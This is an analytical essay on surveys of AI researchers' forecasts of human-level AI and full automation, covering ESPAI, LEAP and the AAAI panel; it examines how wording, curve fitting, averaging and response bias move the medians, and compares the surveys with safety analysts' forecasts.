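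The distinction matters because the events were different kinds of evidence. GPT-4 was a real advance in ability. ChatGPT was less of a technical surprise, at least to specialists, because OpenAI had built it from language models that researchers could already use. Its success showed how useful such a model became after some further training, but it also made AI famous. The letters contained little new evidence about AI, though they showed how many prominent researchers were worried. Yudkowsky's remark that predicting early dates hurt people's status less after ChatGPT applies to surveyed researchers too, although anonymity should weaken the effect.

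Each round of the survey also asked whether progress in the respondent's own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share answering "second half" was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If researchers had cut their forecasts by a third because they saw their own fields accelerating, one might expect a larger rise after 2022. This is weak evidence, because the question covers a whole career and one exceptional year is a small part of that. Most respondents also don't work on large language models, and they could have learnt a lot about AI in general from a breakthrough in someone else's area.

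The 10% year moved much less than the median. Between 2016 and 2023, the median for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the year by which researchers gave it a 10% chance went from 2025 to 2027. For FAOL, the 10% year was 2036 in the first round and 2037 in 2023. Some of this is the effect of time passing, as in the calculation for 2022. Even so, the probability that researchers gave to the 2030s and 2040s changed most.

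Individual forecasts remained far apart. The uncertainty band around the combined curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, which lets them estimate the average opinion more precisely, and not to growing agreement.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

Researchers' forecasts of what would follow HLMI stayed almost the same even as their forecasts of its date changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. The median chance of this happening within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that worldwide technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within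 thirty years.

Safety analysts such as those at the AI Futures Project expect a much faster sequence, in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year or so. In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers about the reasoning behind this, the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was that the argument had an "about even" chance of being broadly correct.

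These answers are hard to reconcile, because a person who gives the argument an even chance should give more than 20% to a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI. The two can be consistent if most of the acceleration comes in the third, fourth and fifth years, or if AI systems take over research well before HLMI and much of the speed-up has already happened by then. The second possibility is close to what the analysts expect. HLMI also requires machines to do every physical job better and more cheaply than people, so AI systems may have automated research years earlier. The surveyed researchers' low figure for the two years after HLMI therefore contradicts the analysts less directly than it appears to.

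### Low response rates

The response rate fell with each survey, from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) doubted the value of a survey that 85% of people ignore. The commenter argued that researchers who are not worried about AI may not have opened it and would have answered differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the related concern that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

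Both objections suggest that the published dates are too early, if the people who are unworried also think powerful AI is far away. Because so many people did not respond, the overall opinion of the invited authors would be much closer to that of the non-respondents than to the survey result. The available evidence is reassuring, since Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023.

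The bias affects the 13-year shift only if it changed between 2022 and 2023. It may have, since ChatGPT could have made researchers who expected early dates more willing to respond. But the response rate fell slightly, from 17% to 15%, so there was no large influx of newly enthusiastic participants.

Other surveys of researchers have had lower response rates. In AI Impacts' guide to its methods, Grace compares ESPAI with a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than ESPAI, but a response rate of only 4%. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias in who replies.

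### The round of December 2024

The latest ESPAI round took place in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1. Models of this kind compute for longer before they answer, and they soon became much better at mathematics and programming. Respondents could only partly take this into account because the method was so new.

AI Impacts did not publish the full report until September 2026, about 21 months after the survey. The preprint on the 2023 round came out less than three months after that survey. In July 2025, replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that the results "should be out soon". Reviews written in the meantime had to use older figures. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, quotes the 2023 survey's forecast of 2047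 for HLMI.

AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the researchers' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The last phrase suggests that forecast dates moved earlier again, but the announcement gives no years for HLMI or FAOL, so it does not show how far they moved. Another ten-year shift would mean that the change after ChatGPT began a trend, while a shift of one or two years would make that change look like a single adjustment.

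One of the survey's task forecasts already looks much too late. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, the month the report came out.

Even a survey published promptly would have become outdated quickly in this period. The December 2024 answers predate almost all the evidence that led safety analysts to revise their dates in 2025 and 2026, including METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic. Whatever the medians were, they reflect what researchers thought two years ago. Comparing them with the analysts' November 2026 forecasts would exaggerate the disagreement between the groups, or perhaps suggest one that doesn't exist.

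### Two surveys outside the series

In March 2025, a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents to its survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

This question was about a method, so the answers don't imply any particular date for AGI, though commentators sometimes quote them as evidence that researchers think it is far away. A respondent could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years, or could believe that scaling will work but that the necessary computing power won't be affordable until 2060. The result also doesn't show how much importance respondents gave to improvements that combine new methods with further scaling, such as the reasoning models of late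 2024.

The AAAI majority does disagree with safety analysts on this question. Cotra gave an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work, and her whole model depends on something like that being true. If the AAAI majority is right, the growth of computing power gives much less information about when AGI will arrive, and a forecast has to depend mainly on how often researchers make fundamental discoveries.

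The AAAI figure can't be added to the ESPAI series, because it isn't tied to a year and comes from a different group. AAAI's conference is only one of the six venues ESPAI covered in 2023. The society also represents branches of AI, such as logic and planning, whose members have less reason to believe in scaling than people who train neural networks.

The second survey is the eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. It ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and did ask for dates. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and in the late 2050s without that assumption.

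The experts surveyed in 2026 seem to expect later dates than the ML researchers surveyed in 2023, even though LEAP's AGI is an easier standard than HLMI because it excludes physical work and sets a looser limit on cost. Differences in design between LEAP and the ESPAI surveys explain this better than a change in researchers' views. It is very unlikely that researchers responded to two and a half years of rapid progress by moving their forecasts about a decade later.

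LEAP's experts are a broader group than researchers who publish machine learning papers, and include economists and policy specialists. Benjamin Todd, whose article on the accuracy of AI forecasts is cited above, joined the panel in August 2025. He had written about the case for AGI by 2030 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and has more in common with the safety analysts than with the typical ESPAI respondent. Todd calls his own LEAP forecasts formal but rushed, so forecasts from a standing panel may not involve much more thought than answers to a 15-minute survey.

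The two projects also differ in how they handle the possibility that AGI never arrives. LEAP has a separate question about it. ESPAI fits each person's answers with a type of curve that always reaches 100% eventually, which rules out "never". *Forecasting AI Progress* notes the same limitation in its own use of these curves. The assumption that AGI will eventually arrive makes the late part of an ESPAI forecast unreliable. It affects the median less, because respondents' answers largely determine the curve in the years they were asked about.

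Other LEAP answers help explain the experts' late date for AGI. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' forecasts imply a gap of about twenty years between AI that can usually do a day's programming unaided and AI that can do nearly all mental work at a professional level.

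Most of the disagreement with safety analysts is about those twenty years. In the analysts' models, AI that can do long programming tasks soon speeds up AI research, so later advances take less time. The LEAP experts apparently expect the remaining abilities to come much more slowly. Even so, in an earlier wave, reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century".

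LEAP at least defines the event precisely enough for someone to check later whether it happened. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts LEAP with the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining what would count as AGI. Because LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, later waves can show whether panelists have changed their minds, which ESPAI's changing samples can't show on their own.

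## How wording and aggregation change a survey's median

The researchers' 2047 date for HLMI depends on how the survey team worded the question and combined the answers. Other reasonable choices give dates from about 2040 to well past 2100.

### From three answers to one curve

The survey software randomly assigns each respondent to one of two formats. Half give the number of years within which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half give the probability that HLMI will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats produce three points on each respondent's probability curve.

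The team then cleans the data. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had nearly 17,800 answers to questions about dates. They dropped 555 in which the probability fell as the years went on, which is impossible, and 568 that were incomplete. If someone had typed "2033" where the form asked for a number of years, they changed it to 10. They changed "never" to 100 million years.

Next, the team fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, often with a long tail of late dates. Each curve has only two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis, so it can match two of a person's points exactly but usually misses the third. The team therefore chooses the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. Finally, they average everyone's probabilities for each year to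 get the group's curve.

Suppose there are only three respondents, whose answers happen to fit gamma curves perfectly:

| Respondent | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| Ben | 4.6 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| Chi | 15 years | 100 years | 332 years |

These are the simplest curves in the gamma family. The chance that the event happens within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the person's median. The median of the three medians is Ben's 30 years. At 28 years, Ana's curve has reached 86%, Ben's 48% and Chi's 18%. The average of these three values is just over 50%, so the median of the averaged curve is 28 years.

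The two methods nearly agree here because Ana's median is about as many times shorter than Ben's as Chi's is longer. They can disagree badly when opinion is lopsided:

| Respondents' medians (years) | Median of the medians | Median of the averaged curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 100 | 30 | 28 |
| 10, 30, 1,000 | 30 | 36 |
| 10, 100, 100 | 100 | 46 |

In the last row, two of the three people expect to wait a century, but Ana's early date pulls the averaged curve down to 46 years. The median of the medians doesn't depend on how early Ana's date is. Both methods are valid, but the median of the medians gives the middle person's forecast, while the averaged curve gives the probability you would hold if you trusted each of the three equally.

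Averaging the years themselves would not work. In the 2023 survey, the mean estimate of when full automation of labor (FAOL) would have a 50% chance of having happened was about 784,000 years away, while the median was 70 years away. Three or four answers of "never" would be enough to produce that mean.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The question format had a large effect on the HLMI date. The combined median was 17 years away, or 2040, for people who named years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away, or 2057, for people who gave probabilities for fixed years. Pooling the two groups gave the published date of 2047.

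This gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so curve fitting did not create it. Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, while among those who gave probabilities, the median answer for 40 years was 50%. Questions about single occupations show the same effect. When asked when machines could do a shop assistant's job, about 85% of those who named a year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier. Among those who gave a probability for 2043, the median answer was only 50%.

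Someone with a definite curve in mind would give the same curve in either format. Most respondents apparently have nothing so definite and work out an answer from the numbers in the question. Perhaps an unsure person writes cautious probabilities when given the years, but picks a round number like 20 when asked for a year count. The survey can't test that explanation, but a twofold difference between the formats is hard to reconcile with settled views.

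Some evidence suggests that the HLMI answers are not arbitrary. The survey also asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI, and what share of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Someone who had seen a quarter of the distance covered in six years would, at a constant pace, have 18 years to go. Grace and colleagues calculated this for each respondent and got a median of 19 years, close to the 17 and 24 years from the direct questions. This check is rough because reaching human level in one area requires much less than doing every task.

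The format effect does not explain why the forecast date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Both rounds used both formats, and even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the overall 2022 figure of 37 years. A constant bias in the wording largely cancels out when the same survey is repeated, but not when a group that names years is compared with one that gives probabilities.

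### Tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in 2023 is much larger than the format effect, but harder to interpret. The combined forecasts put the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI, even though HLMI means machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and such machines could presumably do any job.

The HLMI question also tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the FAOL question does not. Before people reach the FAOL question, they have estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. They therefore have a job that is hard to automate in mind, whereas someone asked about "every task" may picture a long list of ordinary chores. This difference seems a plausible source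 of much of the gap, though nobody has tested it by changing the question order.

Critics of AI surveys have cited the gap as evidence that a change of wording can produce almost any date. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, attributed it to essentially replacing "tasks" with "occupations". Connacher Murphy, who worked on the survey Bouchard criticised, replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent. Murphy has a point, since a job also involves responsibility and judgement about which tasks to do, but that could hardly justify a gap of seven decades when both definitions tell people to ignore any advantage that comes from being human.

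The 17-year format effect is the cleaner measure of how unsettled respondents' views are, because both versions ask about the same event. The 69-year gap also includes any real difference respondents see between tasks and jobs. Still, it shows that the researchers have no stable opinion about the date of full automation for a survey to measure.

Respondents may not realise how much their forecasts differ. Among those who gave a year by which HLMI would be 50% likely, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. Asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% of respondents answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

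### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. He estimated that more than 15% of the curve fits were extremely poor, and replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points. In one of the worst cases, a respondent had put a 90% chance on the event within 150 years, and the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. He also tried several other families of curves and another way to measure errors. None of these changes made much difference to the combined result.

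The method of averaging mattered more, mainly for the early and late parts of the curve. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. In every case he plotted, the median curve started below the mean curve and later overtook it. The example of Ana, Ben and Chi shows why. The median curve is Ben's, which reaches 20% after 10 years and 80% after 70. The mean curve reaches 20% after 7 years because of Ana, and 80% only after 100 because of Chi. In the real data, the two methods gave very similar 50% dates.

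Adamczewski found that, in the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The average lies between the clusters, so the published median of 2116 is close to the year when the two offset each other, and it matches few respondents' own forecasts. He also puts the FAOL median at 2110 under the original method, six years earlier than the published figure.

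Some statisticians recommend a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, but the geometric result drops to 1%. Adamczewski could not use this method on the survey because many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the result. When he capped the extreme answers, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if no answer could be below 10% or above 90%.

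By far the largest change to the headline date came from his decision to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and give them equal weight:

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined median is 26 years later than the usual HLMI figure. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement, and had very low confidence that the median was the better way to average. He argued for combining them partly because of how people quote the survey. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and none gave only the FAOL date.

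He suggests reporting the 20% and 80% dates, 2048 and 2103, along with the range of opinion, instead of a single year. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

### Who answers

All these calculations use answers from the 15% of invited researchers who replied in 2023. That rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Before the main mailing, the team offered one small group $50 and another nothing. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone.

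The team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see which groups were less likely to reply. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

These gaps affect the forecast date only if the people who didn't respond expect different dates. Most of the characteristics had no significant link with the HLMI forecast. The exception was education in Asia. Respondents who took their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and reported a region. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise that share to about 46% and make the forecast date earlier by less than a year.

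Critics have mostly argued that people worried about AI are more eager to take part, that others skip the awkward questions, and that the survey suits its funders. Grace replied on the AI Impacts blog on 31 October 2025 that AI Impacts had deliberately shown most questions to only a fraction of respondents, which made it look as if the rest had skipped them. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. About 15% of the people who opened it left without answering anything, most of them probably before the page that mentions extinction. In 2022 Grace had also tested invitations with and without the logos of organisations known for their concern about AI risk, and the response rates were all 8 to 9% before reminders.

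On funders, Grace argued that money for this work is easy to find and that much of it is spent on the $50 payments, which are meant to reduce bias. This is a fair answer to a charge of deliberate slanting.

The reply addresses people who drop out midway better than those who never open the email. Grace accepts that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents answer differently. Until someone does that, respondents and non-respondents could differ in attitudes that no public record shows, and the difference could matter a good deal. Suppose the non-respondents would have given HLMI an average chance of 40% by 2047, compared with the respondents' 50%. The average for all the invited researchers would then be 41.5%. The averaged curve rises slowly after 2047, taking 63 years to go from 50% to 80%, so the 8.5-point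 shortfall would make the median roughly a decade later.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported one result from LEAP, its expert panel, as a probability when it was a predicted share of panelists. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

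An expert's forecast of the share of panellists who will choose rapid progress can differ from the probability that expert gives it. One expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance and trust every panellist to judge the outcome correctly, which makes the expected share 23%. Another might give it only a 10% chance but expect 80% of panellists to choose it if it happens and 17% to choose it if it doesn't, which also makes the expected share about 23% (8% plus 15.3%). Readers can't tell these views apart from the published average, and some panellists may have misread the question and given a plain probability.

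Bouchard raised the problem in November 2025, and by 2 December the institute had corrected its report. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Murphy defended the design because a question about future votes has a definite answer, so the institute can score people on it. Scoring answers to "was progress rapid?" would first require agreement on who decides.

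Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take roughly eight hours. People who expected less had no lower option, and the choice of scenarios might have raised their expectations. Murphy replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The institute asked only one version of the question, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

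LEAP's 2050 date for AGI relies on a similar method, but one that distorts the result less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen. A majority vote is a definite event, so the answers are real probabilities and dates. However, the dates are for the panel's agreement, which could come some time after AGI itself.

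### How large a difference has to be

When two groups answer the same question in the same format, their medians can still differ because of chance or differences in who replies. Grace and colleagues estimate that, among people who named years, the typical 50% date for HLMI moved 12.5 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. With samples of that size, a gap of less than about five years could be noise. If one group's non-respondents differ from its respondents in some hidden way, the gap may need to be ten years or more to suggest a real difference.

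If the groups answer in different formats, the HLMI result suggests that the gap between their forecasts should count as disagreement only when one group's predicted wait is more than twice the other's. A ratio is safer than a fixed number of years, because a format that adds 17 years to a 17-year forecast would probably not add 17 to a three-year forecast. When the groups are also forecasting different events, even a large gap may mean little. Researchers from the same pool gave dates 69 years apart for two events with nearly the same definition, which is much larger than any gap between a leading safety analyst's median and the researchers' HLMI date.

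By this standard, Cotra's original forecast did not clearly differ from the researchers'. Her date of 2050 was 30 years away when she gave it, and their date of 2060 was 38 years away in 2022. Her revised date of 2040 was 18 years away in August 2022, just under half the researchers' 38 years, which is about the point where a difference becomes meaningful.

The safety leaders who answered in February 2026 gave a median of 2033 for AGI, 14 years earlier than the researchers' 2047. But the leaders had named years, and the typical researcher who named a year in 2023 chose 2043, which narrows the gap to ten years. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, but two other differences would make the leaders' date earlier even if both groups thought alike. The leaders' definition of AGI allowed almost a tenth of roles to remain beyond machines' abilities, and the leaders had seen 28 more months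 of progress.

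## Which group's forecasts moved less after 2020

The surveyed researchers' forecasts look much steadier than Cotra's in a comparison that ends in 2022, but less steady in one that begins then. Between 2019 and 2022, the researchers kept almost the same date for human-level AI, while Cotra moved her date for transformative AI ten years earlier. Over the next year, the researchers moved their date 13 years earlier, and Cotra published no new one.

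| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | ML researchers | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 |
| August 2020 | Kokotajlo | Human-level AGI, loosely defined | 2034 | 14 |
| September 2020 | Cotra | TAI: AI able to make the economy grow ten times faster | 2050 | 30 |
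| Summer 2022 | ML researchers | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | 37 |
| August 2022 | Cotra | TAI, with automated AI research now enough to bring it about | 2040 | 18 |
| October 2023 | ML researchers | HLMI, same wording as 2022 | 2047 | 24 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | HLMI, probably for cognitive tasks only | 2030 | 5 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI | 2029 | 4 |
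| February 2026 | Safety leaders | Machines could do over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 | 7 |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI: professional-level performance in nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody slows development | 2027 | 1 |

The winter 2024–25 figure comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI loosely describes them as junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. In the researchers' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on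 the wording. The AI Digest respondents therefore resemble the safety community more than they resemble the surveyed researchers.

### Calendar years and years remaining

In the table above, only Cotra and the researchers have more than one date for roughly the same event.

| Period | Researchers' date | Researchers' wait | Cotra's date | Cotra's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 to 2022 | No change | 41 to 37 years (−10%) | 10 years earlier | 30 to 18 years (−40%) |
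| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | 37 to 24 years (−35%) | No new date | 18 to 17 years (−6%) |
| 2019–20 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | 41 to 24 years (−41%) | 10 years earlier | 30 to 17 years (−43%) |

By 2023, the surveyed researchers and Cotra had each cut their forecast of the time remaining by about two-fifths, which was 17 years for the researchers and 13 for Cotra. The passage of time accounts for four of the researchers' 17 years and three of Cotra's 13.

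The "no change" is slightly misleading. The 2019 survey used an easier definition and probably got an earlier date than it would have for HLMI, so researchers' forecasts may have moved a little by 2022. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which used the same wording, the forecast date moved by one year.

The comparison is harder to extend to 2026 because there is no date from the December 2024 survey. The researchers' latest available forecast is therefore 2047, and their 13-year shift is probably a minimum. LEAP's 2050 forecast can't replace 2047 because the LEAP experts are a different and broader group.

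Cotra's January 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence covered events in that year and did not include a new median for TAI. Any median before 2037 would make her total shift larger than the researchers' 13 years. Her median is probably that early, since she wrote in November that a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year.

Kokotajlo's forecast moved about half as much as the researchers' did. When he drew his curve in 2020, he put human-level AGI in late 2034, and a year later he put it in 2030. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, which puts their medians around 2028. Those medians are six or seven years earlier than his 2020 date, and he had made most of that change by 2021.

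Of the three series, Kokotajlo's forecasts moved least and Cotra's probably moved most, with the surveyed researchers' in between, so neither group as a whole moved less.

The safety community's best-known forecast moved further than either analyst's own forecast did. In 2020 it was Cotra's 2050, and by April 2025 it was Kokotajlo's 2028, which is 22 years earlier. But Kokotajlo's own date in 2020 was already 2034. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) describes a debate in which dates now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If people with later dates get less attention than they used to, the range of published forecasts can move earlier even when few individuals change their minds.

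### Problems with comparing the shifts

Measuring revisions in calendar years makes forecasters with early dates look steadier, because they cannot move their dates as much earlier as other forecasters can. In 2022, for example, nobody could have moved a 2034 forecast 13 years earlier, since that would have put the event in 2021.

Measuring the percentage change in the remaining wait has the opposite fault, because it makes forecasts of nearer dates seem to move more. If Kokotajlo had kept his 2034 forecast from 2020 until 2026, his wait would have fallen from 14 years to eight, or 43%, without any change of mind. The wait for someone who kept a 2060 forecast over the same period would have fallen by only 15%.

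Probabilities for a fixed year avoid both problems. Cotra's probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35% between 2020 and 2022. The researchers gave no published figure for 2036, but drawing a straight line between the years to which they gave 10% and 50% yields a rough one:

- **2016 survey:** 22%
- **2022 survey:** 19%
- **2023 survey:** 28%

On this measure, the researchers moved nine percentage points between 2022 and 2023, less than half of Cotra's 20, although their median year moved further than Cotra's. Most of the change in their forecasts was for the 2040s and later. Cotra started slightly below the researchers and finished above them, which the median years don't show.

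The dates for a 10% chance show a similar pattern. Cotra's 2020 model gave a 10% chance by 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten, and in 2022 she put that date at about 2026. The surveyed researchers' date moved from 2029 to 2027.

Even this comparison is between a TAI forecast and an HLMI forecast, and the same news should not move both equally. A better language model is direct evidence about automating AI research, which by 2022 Cotra thought would be enough for TAI. It is much weaker evidence about when robots will be able to rewire a house, which HLMI requires. The same person could therefore react to GPT-4 by moving their TAI forecast ten years and their HLMI forecast only five. Cotra had also changed her view of what TAI would take, while the researchers answered the same question in 2022 and 2023.

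One person's forecast is also noisier than an average. Cotra wrote that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different probabilities on different days. When a commenter questioned the 10% she gave for 2026, she said she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028 but might not feel that way by the end of the day. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI is an average of 1,714 people's answers. If those answers vary from day to day independently of one another, averaging reduces the variation by a factor of about 40.

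The amount of movement recorded also depends on how often people forecast. The AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months, while ESPAI went six years between its first two rounds. An infrequent survey misses any change that reverses between rounds. On Metaculus, where users can update at any time, the median for the harder AGI question shifted by only seven months overall between February 2025 and the second half of 2026, but during that period it moved more than three years later and then most of the way back.

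Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls a similar reversal in opinion generally. He was preparing a video about why so many experts had moved their dates later during 2025, but many of them moved their dates earlier again before he could publish it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he called them powerful alien tools. An annual survey of people like Karpathy could have missed this period of pessimism.

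### People who answered twice

Asking the same people again removes one of these problems, since the sample can't change. The organisers of the 2019 survey did this on a small scale by writing to all 352 respondents from 2016, of whom 84 replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares two sets of answers, given a little over three years apart, from the 49 people whose forecasts could be matched. These 49 answered the original HLMI question both times, although the new respondents in 2019 got the looser definition.

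The combined median forecast of these 49 respondents moved from 2062 to 2076. Three years passed between the two forecasts, so the expected wait grew by 11 years, from 46 to 57. The shift was not statistically significant, and in a group this small it could easily be due to chance. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 was almost as large, but it came from much bigger samples, and chance would rarely produce it.

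People who took their first degree in Asia were also underrepresented in the panel, making up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who did not. People educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates, so this could make the panel's dates later in both years, but it does not obviously explain why the dates changed.

These results are consistent with individual answers being unstable and the average of a large sample being stable. Between the full 2016 and 2019 samples, the forecast changed by only two years. A simpler explanation than a real shift in the 49 people's views is that many of them could not have reproduced their 2016 answers a month later. If their views were firm, they must have become markedly more cautious while the profession as a whole did not. The survey did not ask anyone again after such a short interval, so its results can't be used to separate changes of mind from random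 variation in people's answers.

A larger panel gives better evidence, though not about dates. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how much AI would matter by 2040. They answered using the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which rates technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", score 7, while electricity scores 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10.

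Across both rounds, 264 experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments) answered the question. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than that.

These changes are small, given that AI agents became useful to programmers during those nine months. Individual forecasts moved more than the average suggests, because decreases offset many of the increases. More than a quarter of participants changed their answer by over one point, which is the difference between electricity and agriculture on the scale. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, even though the experts knew more about AI.

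Over three months of that period, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project. The two questions differ so much that comparing the revisions shows little, even though this one seems far larger. For example, someone can decide that programming will be automated two years sooner and still expect AI to be about as important as electricity in 2040.

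### How far a rational forecaster should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, work out mathematically how much a forecaster's probabilities should change. They consider someone who starts with a correct probability and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. They measure total movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

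Their central result is that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. It follows from one property of rational forecasts, which is that today's probability p must equal the average of the probabilities q that the forecaster might hold tomorrow. Otherwise she could improve her forecast by moving it now. Writing E for an average over what might happen:

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

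expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so a forecast that starts at probability p has an expected total movement of p(1 − p).

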